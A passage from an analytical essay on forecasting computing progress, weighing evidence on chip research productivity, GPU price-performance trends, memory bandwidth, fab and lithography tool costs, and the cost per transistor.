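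Even total spending is uncertain. To estimate the world's hardware R&D, Epoch AI started with Intel's $17.5 billion and assumed that about 100 companies followed a standard pattern where the second spends half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. This gives about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up to $100 billion, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction.

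The strongest criticism of the 18-fold rise is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They first object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because a modern chip generation adds far more transistors than one in 1971 did. The definition matters for a claim about human creativity, but less for a compute forecast, which is about percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that percentage growth in transistor counts has very probably become harder.

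They also show how a few plausible corrections could remove the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues had already found that counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold. If half of that research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold. If the best engineers have also moved to software, and the remaining researchers each produce a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears. If ageing companies have also become half as good at using ideas, the effective effort behind each doubling has fallen by half.

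A forecaster can put less weight on the last two corrections, because a chip company with less talented staff or slower management still has to hire more people to keep up the pace. The first two matter more because they change the estimate of how much research went into the trend. If research effort rose fourfold over 43 years, or about 3.2% a year, then effort growing 3% a year would keep transistor counts doubling about every 2.1 years. If it rose 8-fold, the doubling time would eventually be 3.2 years, and if it rose 18-fold, about 4.6 years.

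Guzey and colleagues also argue that studying one technology can't show how hard progress will be in the next. An economist who measured research on vacuum tubes would have learned nothing about how hard it would be to improve transistors. Kurzweil's argument about successive paradigms also depends on the possibility that the next technology will differ in this way, which an elasticity fitted to silicon chips leaves out. But a forecaster who expects a new technology to restore fast growth has to say how much research that would take, and there are no data on that yet.

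Forecasts of this kind have also had little outside testing. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for independent groups to challenge the core assumptions of compute-based models and compare the models' predictions with what happens. Models built from inputs are easier to test this way than a straight-line extrapolation. If price-performance grows faster than Davidson's model predicts, for example, data on R&D budgets can show whether he misjudged the spending or the return on it.

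## How steady measured price-performance has been

Some forecasters extend the price-performance trend directly and others derive it from research budgets, but both fit their numbers to measurements of past growth, which vary a lot. In a 2022 study, Epoch AI listed two earlier estimates for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic. A 2018 estimate had FLOP/s per dollar doubling every 1.5 years, and a 2019 estimate had it doubling every 4.4 years. Over 50 years, the faster rate would produce about four million times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the slower one.

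Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as performance and whose price it uses.

### The long record

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did arithmetic by hand, depending on the standard used. Both ends of that range imply similar long-run rates, because they differ by only 5.5 doublings out of more than 40.

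The measured rate depends much more on the starting date. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling every 1.6 years. In a later version, Nordhaus (2002) put growth since 1900 at 30 to 35% a year, a doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years. The longer average is slower because it includes decades of little progress. Nordhaus thought efficiency had risen perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War.

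Moravec, by contrast, has calculation becoming a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, though he may have been comparing speeds where Nordhaus compared costs. If Nordhaus is right, fast growth began with the machines of the 1940s and clearly continued through only two of the changes in Kurzweil's chain of paradigms, from vacuum tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits. Laplace's rule then gives a 75% chance that fast growth will continue through the next change, instead of 83%.

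Growth wasn't constant after 1940 either. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* estimates from Nordhaus's series that price-performance improved about tenfold every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. That is a doubling every 1.2 years, so some earlier decades must have been slower than the average.

The choice of unit also makes a large difference. Nordhaus counted standardized operations, while most of the older series count instructions per second. In an estimate collected by Epoch AI, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a doubling time of 1.7 years for instructions per second per dollar but 2.3 years for FLOP/s per dollar. Compounded over 60 years, the two rates give improvements that differ by a factor of nearly 600.

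This weakens one of Cotra's reasons for expecting a recovery, which is that price-performance used to double every one to two years. In FLOP/s, the unit her forecast needs, the older doubling time may have been only slightly shorter than her 2.5 years.

### The dispute over processor prices

Economists study the same question with quality-adjusted price indexes, like those in Tuomi's survey. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used a matched-model index for microprocessors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. This kind of index compares each chip's price with its own earlier price. In the bureau's index, prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013.

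Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argued that most of this slowdown came from how prices were measured. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 all year, then brings out one that is twice as fast for the same price. Buyers now get twice as much for their money, but neither chip's price has changed, so a matched-model index shows no decline. The method had worked well while Intel routinely cut the prices of old chips to keep them competitive with new ones. Within a year of release, Intel had cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about a fifth of those it introduced after 2009.

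Byrne and his co-authors used a hedonic index instead, which estimates how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient d gives the change in the log of price for a chip of constant performance. For 2004 to 2005 it was −0.552, and e^(−0.552) is about 0.58, so the price of a given level of performance fell 42%. Performance here means scores on standard tasks from SPEC, a non-profit that sets benchmarks for computers. The preferred version used only prices from a chip's first year on sale, because Intel might have been discounting older chips without showing it on its price list.

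| Index for Intel desktop processors | Fall per year, 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 | Halving time, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% | 1.3 years |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% | 2.2 years |
| Technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% | 4.6 years |
| Official matched-model index | 48% | 26% | 6% | 11 years |

The preferred index falls at a similar average rate in all three periods, but its annual falls range from 22% in the last year to 64% between 2010 and 2011. Without that exceptional year, the average annual fall for 2009 to 2013 would have been 32%, indicating a slowdown.

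The economist Kenneth Flamm reached the opposite conclusion from the same company's price lists. His draft *Measuring Moore's Law* (2017) adjusted prices for technical features such as clock speed, number of cores and power use. The adjusted prices fell 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, 14% a year over the next two years, 37% a year from 2006 to 2009, and 3% a year from late 2010 to 2014, a rate at which prices take more than 20 years to halve.

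Flamm objected that a chip's price depends on its manufacturing cost as well as its speed, so SPEC scores alone can't fully explain it. In the revised draft, Flamm (2020) simulated a market in which quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, and a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. The simulation shows that this error is possible but doesn't show that Byrne and colleagues made it. But according to Flamm, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics found much smaller price falls when they reran a similar analysis that included other chip features.

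Byrne and colleagues' results cast doubt on regressions like Flamm's, which use technical features to measure chip quality. When they tried this approach, their quality measure tracked clock speed almost exactly. SPEC benchmark scores kept rising from 2010 to 2013, but the measure stayed flat, which would implausibly mean that chips stopped improving in those years.

Flamm also tested the idea of hidden discounts, using 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 Intel processors. If Intel had begun discounting older chips heavily after 2006, their retail prices should have started to fall further below list prices as the chips aged. He found no such change. This evidence is useful but limited, because his retail data end in January 2011 and the indexes disagree most about the years after 2009.

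Neither index measures performance per dollar, so a compute forecaster doesn't need to decide who is right. In the preferred regressions of Byrne and colleagues, b was between 2 and 4 for every pair of years from 2003 on, and usually about 2.6. At 2.6, a chip that was 10% faster sold for about 28% more, so the index counts a 10% gain in speed as worth 28%. But the gain is only 10% for a buyer who just wants more calculation and can get it by buying more chips.

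Their own figures allow a simpler calculation. The average listed price of new desktop chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Average SPEC performance rose 41% a year up to 2004 and 29% a year afterwards:

2000–2004: 1.41 ÷ 0.89 = 1.58, a doubling every 1.5 years

2004–2013: 1.29 ÷ 0.89 = 1.45, a doubling every 1.9 years

On this measure, processor improvement slowed moderately but continued at a good pace. The scores after 2004 apply to work that can run on several cores at once. For single tasks, Flamm found that Intel's performance grew only 17 to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016. Combined with the same fall in listed prices, that means price-performance doubled every 2.0 to 2.5 years.

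### Memory, wafers and transistors

Price declines for other chips slowed more clearly. DRAM prices fell about 45% a year in the late 1970s, 17% a year in the early 1990s and 46% a year in the late 1990s, according to price indexes Flamm compiled. Korean export prices for DRAM fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year from 2011 to 2016.

Companies that design chips but don't own a fab, such as the GPU designers Nvidia and AMD, buy finished wafers from contract manufacturers. Flamm cites an index by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels in which quality-adjusted wafer prices fell 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010, the index's last year. According to Flamm, Nvidia and AMD both skipped a process node because of rising costs, and took five years, from 2011 to 2016, to move beyond the 28-nanometre generation.

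Intel maintained that its own transistors were still getting cheaper as quickly as before, but its figures are inconsistent. Flamm compared presentations that Intel gave to investors in 2012 and 2015. The 2012 presentation shows the cost of a transistor falling about ninefold between early 2004 and 2012, halving every 2.6 years. The 2015 presentation shows it falling less than fourfold for the same factories over the same period, halving every 4.2 years. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed how it defined transistor density.

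Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers. They found that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly and that the decline had slowed only since the mid-2010s, about ten years after the slowdown in Flamm's processor prices. People who could move their work to GPUs or rented machines avoided some of the slowdown in desktop processors, so an index for one kind of chip can stall while the cheapest way of doing a calculation keeps improving.

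### Three studies of GPUs and AI chips

AI forecasts depend mostly on GPUs and similar chips, and three studies measure these directly.

The 2022 study by Epoch AI covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many for games. It fitted a single exponential to their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar and found a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval was 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could easily be chance. Part of the difference may also come from a one-time shift in which GPUs researchers used, from ones that offered average value for money to ones that were among the best available.

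Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and colleagues (2026) studied only Nvidia's data-centre chips in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They collected data on 102 models released from 2007 to 2025, found launch prices for about two-thirds of them, and fitted separate trends for different kinds of performance. Epoch AI's 2026 study covered 24 chips from several companies and weighted each by what buyers spent on it in each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

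| Study | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022 | 32-bit FLOP/s, all GPUs | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI 2022 | 32-bit FLOP/s, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI 2022 | 32-bit FLOP/s, best value each month | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit FLOP/s | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit FLOP/s | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
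| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years |
| Epoch AI 2026 | Bit-operations per second, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

The 2022 result also bears on the slow decade that Cotra and Barnett argued about. Barnett took his 3.5-year halving time from Median Group, which corrected its estimates after Epoch AI found problems in them. Epoch AI lists the group's doubling time as 1.5 years, less than half of Barnett's figure. The decade from 2008 to 2018 also falls within the period Epoch AI measured. If price-performance had doubled only every 3.5 years in that decade, it would have had to double about every 1.5 years in the remaining five years to reach Epoch AI's average of 2.46 years. That could have happened, but a milder slowdown seems more likely.

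### Shorter numbers and specialised circuits

Neural networks still work well with less precise numbers, so Nvidia has put much of its effort into formats of 16 bits or fewer. It added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and in 2017 it introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit these two changes with raising 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

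The 16-bit trend includes the tenfold jump from tensor cores. At a doubling time of 2.0 years, price-performance doubles about nine times between 2007 and 2025, and the jump accounts for 3.3 of those doublings. If the whole jump was a one-time gain, the rest took 3.2 years each. That figure is probably too long, because tensor cores take up chip space that Nvidia would otherwise have used for ordinary circuits. Still, the underlying rate for 16-bit arithmetic must be somewhat slower than one doubling every two years.

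The 32-bit trend has a smaller version of the same problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32, a format Nvidia added to its tensor cores in 2020, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, although it is less precise.

Comparing speeds across different number formats makes progress look much faster than it was. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in AI performance over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion. The starting figure is for 16-bit numbers and the final one is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of about four. The final figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles peak speed when at least half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a suitable pattern. Without these two factors, the gain per chip is about 130-fold, and the chips also became larger and more expensive.

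Epoch AI's 2026 measure counts bit-operations to avoid this problem, so if halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, the score doesn't change. This works for most chips, but apparently not for the GB300, the Nvidia chip that took the largest share of spending at the end of 2025. Epoch AI says it has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second equal about 300 trillion bit-operations, so the GB300 should manage about 60,000 trillion. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the closely related B300 has these speeds:

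4-bit: 14,000 trillion operations × 4 bits = 56,000 trillion bit-operations

8-bit: 4,500 trillion operations × 8 bits = 36,000 trillion bit-operations

Only the GB300's 4-bit speed is consistent with a 200-fold gain. Nvidia made 4-bit arithmetic disproportionately fast on this chip, so someone who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic gets about a third less from it than Epoch AI's score implies. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as the older H100, not 2.3 times.

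That one chip noticeably changes the overall trend. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, average performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year. Scoring the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers this to about 30% a year, a doubling every 2.6 years. Both rates compare only the first and last quarters. The 49% is higher because it comes from a line fitted to all twelve quarters, which is steeper because most of the growth came in the middle.

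### What buyers pay

Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices without adjusting for inflation and find that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year. Epoch AI's 2026 study reports 49% in constant dollars, or 45% without adjusting for inflation. With inflation of about 2.5% a year, the 40.8% would become about 44% in constant dollars, so the inflation adjustment explains roughly half of the gap between the two headline figures.

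Launch prices are also uncertain, because Nvidia doesn't usually announce an official price for its best data centre chips and large customers negotiate their own deals. Epoch AI therefore estimated what buyers were paying from reported transactions and executives' statements. It priced Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what they cost to procure, which makes their price-performance look very high (almost six times the H100's for one Google chip), but these chips have little effect on the average. The two that Epoch AI lists separately took about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average by about 6%.

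Prices tend to rise with performance, so performance per dollar is steadier than performance alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 32-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre GPUs grew 51% a year, compared with 28% in earlier Epoch AI work on a wider range of chips. Per dollar, the two rates were 31% and 30%, because the launch prices of Nvidia's data centre GPUs rose 14.8% a year, which offset most of their faster growth in speed. Baily and colleagues found that the price of a FLOP/s fell about 24% a year, which is a halving time of 2.5 years, although their separate rates for speed and price imply a halving time closer to three years.

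Studies that weight chips by spending also record an improvement only as people buy the new model, while unweighted studies of all chips on the market record it when the model appears. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, average performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money was still going to the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB300. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose only about 2%, after rising 16 to 25% in each of the previous four quarters.

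The series therefore contains one change of generation. Epoch AI's confidence interval of 36 to 66% reflects the scatter of the twelve quarters around a straight line, and is of little use for predicting whether the next generation will bring a similar gain or when it will arrive. A comparison over more generations gives about the same rate, though. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was nine years earlier, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. That figure includes the gains from tensor cores and from the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic.

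### Peak speed and memory

All three studies use peak speed, the most operations a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Real programs are slower, partly because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can work on them. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch per second. Roughly,

achievable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

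Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance grew 32.5% a year faster than bandwidth. Compounded from 2007 to 2025, that gap means a program has to do about 160 times as many operations on each byte to keep the chip equally busy. Unlike many other calculations, training large neural networks allows a lot of this reuse of data, because it consists mostly of multiplying big blocks of numbers.

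For a program whose speed depends on bandwidth, the relevant price-performance trend is bandwidth per dollar. Over the 18 years, the fitted trends imply that 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar rose about 470-fold and bandwidth per dollar only about 4-fold. A bandwidth-limited program would therefore have seen almost none of the improvement that compute forecasts extend. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers also helps such a program a little, because a chip can fetch twice as many of them in the same time.

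In 2016, Nvidia's data centre GPUs began using high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor. Their memory bandwidth has grown much faster since. But GPUs with this memory also cost more, so memory capacity and bandwidth per dollar grew at about the same slow rates with it as without it.

Moravec's observation that computers keep a constant ratio of memory to speed does not hold for these chips. Designers have increased speed faster than memory, and programmers have rearranged their calculations to need less memory. This can sustain growth in FLOP/s per dollar, but each further step requires more work on the software.

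### The memory shortage

By early 2026, demand from AI data centres had caused a shortage of memory chips and raised their prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between computing and memory, and think it could slow AI development.

None of the three studies would show the effect yet. The two recent ones stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also gives most chips one purchase price for their whole time on sale, so it would miss a later increase, and it doesn't use rental prices. The exception is the H100, which Epoch AI estimates cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. That fall of about 7% a year is far slower than the growth in performance per dollar across all chips. Most of the gain came from new models, and a matched-model index would have missed it.

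A rise in memory prices would delay the trend rather than change its slope, unless prices kept rising year after year. For example, if memory makes up a fifth of the price of an AI chip and doubles in price, the chip costs 20% more. If price-performance grows 40.8% a year, that increase sets it back by about six months.

Memory prices have also stalled before without stopping improvements in GPU price-performance. DRAM prices barely moved from 2011 to 2016, during the period in which Epoch AI found GPU price-performance doubling every 2.46 years. A similar stall could matter more now, because data centre GPUs carry much more memory than they did then. The B300 has 270 gigabytes, compared with 16 in the first V100 in 2017.

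### Which version of the trend is steady

The steadiest measure of price-performance is peak 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, which has doubled about every 2.5 years since 2006. Epoch AI found this rate for GPUs of all kinds, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found it for Nvidia's data centre chips, though many of the same chips appear in both studies. The doubling time is close to the 2.3 years that Sandberg and Bostrom found for FLOP/s earlier in the history of computing. Cotra's rate fits this measure well.

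Measured price-performance has been steady only as an average over many years. GPU makers spent five years on one process node, Nvidia got its largest gains from a few design changes, and buyers in 2023 saw almost no improvement. Depending on which three-year period they looked at, a forecaster could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped or sped up sharply.

AI training mostly uses number formats shorter than 32 bits. Price-performance in these formats has doubled about every two years or slightly faster, but that rate includes gains from the introduction of tensor cores and, in Epoch AI's latest figures, from an unusually fast 4-bit mode. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates, because so many of the gains came from changes like these. For a forecast that runs for decades, the slower 32-bit rate is the better guide to progress after such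 gains run out, but even that rate will hold only if software can keep working with relatively less memory.

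## What fabs have cost and what they produce

The objection based on fab costs assumes that Rock's law will hold for decades, so the law needs the same check against data as price-performance. A new leading-edge fab cost about $2 billion in 1995. If that cost had doubled every four years, as Rock's law predicts, a fab in 2020 would have cost about $150 billion, but TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion.

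The four-year figure fits the 1980s and early 1990s fairly well. Since then fab cost has grown at about half that pace, and much of the growth came from companies building larger fabs.

### Fab costs since 1980

Published fab costs are hard to compare because some cover one building and others a campus. Flash-memory plants also need fewer of the most expensive machines than processor plants, and capacities differ more than tenfold. The table therefore includes each plant's cost divided by the number of wafers it can process in a year. This isn't the cost of making a wafer, because a plant runs for many years.

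| Plant | Cost | What the cost covers | Wafers per month | Cost per wafer of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor plants, 1995 | over $2 billion | One fab, 200 mm wafers | 22,000 | about $7,700 |
| Toshiba flash plant, 2010 | $8.5 billion | One fab, 300 mm wafers | 240,000 | about $3,000 |
| TSMC Fab 15, begun 2010 | $9.3 billion | One site built in phases, 300 mm wafers | 100,000 | about $7,800 |
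| TSMC Fab 18, 2020 | $17 billion | Three phases on one site, 300 mm wafers | 83,000 | about $17,000 |
| TSMC Arizona, 2022 plan | $40 billion | Two fabs, 300 mm wafers | 50,000 | about $67,000 |
| TSMC Arizona, 2025 plan | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre | – | – |

The 1995 row combines Moore's cost of over $2 billion with the 5,000 wafers a week on his chart of plant costs. If the $2 billion plants could process more wafers than that, their cost per wafer was lower. The Toshiba figures come from *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?* (Hutcheson, 2010), and the cost of Fab 15 comes from an encyclopedia entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL. TSMC announced the other capacities and the Arizona plans. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

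*The Fab*, an anonymous web book, puts the cost of a fab in 1980 at about $200 million. This is weak evidence, but it extends the series back another 15 years.

| Period | Change in fab cost | Doubling time | Doubling time after US inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | $200 million to $2 billion | 4.5 years | 6.2 years |
| 1995–2010 | $2 billion to $9.3 billion | 6.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 2010–2020 | $9.3 billion to $17 billion | 11.5 years | 16 years |
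| 1980–2020 | $200 million to $17 billion | 6.2 years | 8.4 years |

Each row is based on two plants, so the exact figures mean little, but the slowdown in fab cost growth is large. Between 1995 and 2020, the cost of a fab doubled about every eight years, or every eleven after inflation. If costs keep doubling every eight years and the world economy doubles every 14 years in nominal dollars, the date when one fab would cost as much as the world's annual output moves from this century to the twenty-third.

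Costs since 2020 are harder to estimate. If the six Arizona fabs accounted for the whole $165 billion, each would cost $27.5 billion, a doubling every seven years since Fab 18. But the total includes other buildings, and construction costs more in the United States than in Taiwan. The consultancy Simon-Kucher estimates that an advanced fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion, which would mean almost no increase since Fab 18.

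The doubling time also depends on what counts as one fab. TSMC planned Fab 18 as three phases, each with a capacity of about 28,000 wafers a month, close to that on Moore's chart. If each phase counts as a separate fab, the cost per fab is about $5.7 billion and the doubling time since 1995 is 17 years instead of eight.

### How much of the rise is size

Fab 18 cost 8.5 times as much as a $2 billion plant of 1995, but it can process about 8.7 times as much silicon a year, because it handles 3.8 times as many wafers and each wafer has 2.25 times the area. Yearly capacity therefore cost about the same per unit of wafer area in 2020 as in 1995, before adjusting for inflation.

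The cost per wafer of capacity was about the same for Fab 15 as for the 1995 plants, even though Fab 15's wafers are larger. By Fab 18, that cost had more than doubled.

Hutcheson reported the flat part of this trend in 2010, when a reader asked about a prediction that fabs would soon cost $100 billion. He answered that fab depreciation per wafer had been flat for 20 years and had fallen per unit of area. He said the Toshiba plant looked expensive because it was big. It cost about $3.5 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity, which companies had been paying for a memory plant of that size for ten years. He called ever-rising fab costs a myth that academics kept alive by citing one another, since good data was expensive. His firm sold such data, but the TSMC and Moore figures support him up to about 2010. They also suggest that the flat trend ended soon after he wrote.

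Larger fabs need more customers, and the companies that stayed at the leading edge gained them as others dropped out. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, the number of companies with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016. If the companies at the leading edge had always split the market equally, each survivor's share would have grown 14% a year. That growth can't continue for long with only four companies left.

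The industry's total spending on equipment barely grew in those years. SupplyChainBrain's *Capital Equipment for Semiconductor Industry May See Slower Growth* (2016), which summarises work by McKinsey, puts equipment makers' revenue at $37 billion in 2004 and $38 billion in 2014. Total spending could stay level while each fab became more expensive because the industry built fewer fabs.

### Rival estimates of the growth rate

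*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* also reports that fab cost grew 11% a year over 25 years, which means it doubled every 6.6 years. This is close to the rate in the table for 1980 to 2020. The same passage mentions the chipmakers' quip that fab cost doubles every four years, as though the two rates agreed. Over 25 years, 11% annual growth multiplies the cost by about 14, while doubling every four years multiplies it by 76.

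The chip-industry commenter offers McKinsey's figure of 13% annual growth for 2001 to 2014 as an alternative to Rock's law. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* attributes a 13% rate for those years to Santhanam and colleagues, but there it includes the cost of developing the manufacturing process as well as the cost of the fab. Using it for fabs alone will probably overstate how fast fab costs grew.

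Accounts of fab costs levelling off in the late 1990s usually cite Ross, whose version of Rock's law covers only tools. Hutcheson's depreciation figure is better evidence for a plateau, but it applies to plants of a fixed capacity, and the headline cost of a leading-edge fab kept rising.

Individual figures for the cost of a fab vary too much to form a time series. The EPFL entry gives $14 billion for 2015, but also says that a new fab costs over $1 billion and that $3 billion to $4 billion isn't uncommon. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the cost of building and equipping a next-generation fab in 2017 at about $7 billion, so charting this with the 2015 figure would suggest that fab costs halved in two years.

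Some writers mistake the price of one tool for the cost of a whole fab. IET's *The price of independence* gives the cost of fitting out a fab as $12,000 in the late 1960s, $12 million in the late 1990s and well over $12 billion today, but the first two figures are Moore's prices for a single piece of equipment. A whole fab in the late 1990s cost more than a hundred times $12 million.

### Lithography tool prices

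Rock's law does much better as a rule about lithography tools, which are the most expensive machines in a fab.

| Year | Leading tool | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Projection aligner | over $100,000 |
| 1990 | Stepper using 365 nm light | just over $1 million |
| 2002 | Scanner using 193 nm light | about $10 million |
| 2004 | Newer 193 nm scanner | over $20 million |
| About 2019 | EUV scanner | over $100 million |
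| About 2024 | High-NA EUV scanner | $275 million to $380 million |

High-NA machines collect EUV light over a wider angle, which lets them print finer details. The Chip Letter reported the lower price, and *The Fab* gives the higher one. Depending on which price is used, the cost of the leading tool has doubled every 4.2 to 4.4 years since 1974. Moore's figures gave a faster rate because they started with the $12,000 tools of 1968.

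Tool prices could rise faster than fab costs because lithography is only part of a fab, and because newer tools do much more work. Moore worried in 1995 that the much more expensive tools still processed no more wafers an hour than in 1968, although the wafers had 16 times the area. That comparison leaves out the finer patterns. A data table in Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, makes it possible to include them. Suppose the tool prints a grid of square spots, each as wide as the finest line it can make. Between 1974 and 2004:

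wafers per hour rose from 30 to 125, about 4.2-fold

area per wafer rose about 22-fold, for a change from 63.5 mm to 300 mm wafers

spots per square centimetre rose about 3,100-fold

spots per hour rose 4.2 × 22 × 3,100 ≈ 290,000-fold

Even though the tool's price rose about 200-fold, it printed about 1,400 times as many spots per hour per dollar of its price, a doubling every 2.9 years. The productivity reply to the fab cost objection was therefore clearly right for those 30 years.

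The step to High-NA looks much smaller. These machines print details about 8 nanometres wide, compared with 13 for ordinary EUV machines, so they fit about 2.6 times as many spots into the same area. *The Fab* puts the price of an ordinary EUV machine at about $180 million. If both kinds process wafers at the same speed, High-NA prints only 25% to 70% more spots per dollar, depending on which High-NA price is right. At the old rate, that gain would have taken one to two years. This comparison leaves out the money High-NA can save by replacing several passes with one.

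### What a square centimetre holds and sells for

Chipmakers' output of transistors grew much faster than the cost of their plants. *Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2003) tabulates the industry's revenue, silicon area and transistor output. The average square centimetre of silicon held about 3,000 transistors in 1976 and 27 million in 2002, a doubling every two years. Dividing revenue by area gives about $2.40 per square centimetre in 1976 and $5.50 in 2002. The average price of a transistor therefore fell about 3,900-fold over the 26 years, halving every 2.2 years.

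| Period | Average price of a transistor halved every |
|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 3.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 2.5 years |
| 1995–2002 | 1.3 years |

Transistor prices fell fastest in the years just after Moore's warning about $2 billion plants. The technology slump of 2001 caused part of that fall, but prices were already halving every 1.4 years between 1995 and 2000. These are selling prices averaged over every kind of chip, so the average also falls when memory chips, which hold many cheap transistors, make up more of the total.

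Flamm estimates that new process nodes cut the cost of making a transistor by 20 to 30% a year while the old progression lasted, halving it about every two to three years. So for most of the industry's history, transistors got cheaper even though fabs got more expensive, as TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued.

### Whether transistors stopped getting cheaper after 28 nanometres

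Around 2012 several people in the industry said that this had ended, or soon would. In *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?*, Or-Bach (2012) wrote that shrinking transistors no longer lowered their average cost. He cited a chart by the consultancy IBS and a report saying that Nvidia considered TSMC's 20 nm process essentially worthless. Or-Bach had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because his company, MonolithIC 3D, was promoting an alternative to shrinking.

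Bauer, Veira and Weig were more cautious in McKinsey's *Moore's law* (2013), warning that cost per transistor could level off below 28 nm. The tools of the time couldn't print such fine patterns in one pass, so chipmakers had to split each layer's pattern across two or more passes. Going from single patterning at 32 nm to double patterning at 22 nm could double the steps per layer and raise its cost by 50%.

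But their own total for that step doesn't show the cost per transistor flattening. They estimated that moving from 32 to 22 nm raised typical fabrication costs by about 40%. If transistors shrank in proportion to the node names, about 2.1 times as many fitted on a wafer, so each would have cost about a third less. For the cost per transistor to flatten, later nodes had to bring smaller gains in density, larger rises in fabrication costs, or both.

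Fab 15 began with 28 nm chips and Fab 18 with 5 nm chips, so each fab's cost can be combined with the transistor density of Nvidia processors made on the same kind of process. The 5 nm column uses the H100, which TSMC makes on a variant of its 5 nm process.

| | 28 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Fab cost per wafer of yearly capacity | $7,800 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia processor | K20X (2012) | H100 (2022) |
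| Transistors per square millimetre | 13 million | 98 million |
| Transistors per wafer, ignoring waste | 0.9 trillion | 6.9 trillion |
| Fab cost per billion transistors of yearly capacity | $8.50 | $2.50 |

Capital cost per transistor fell about 3.5-fold in the ten years between these chips, halving every five and a half years. Transistor costs had fallen much faster before that.

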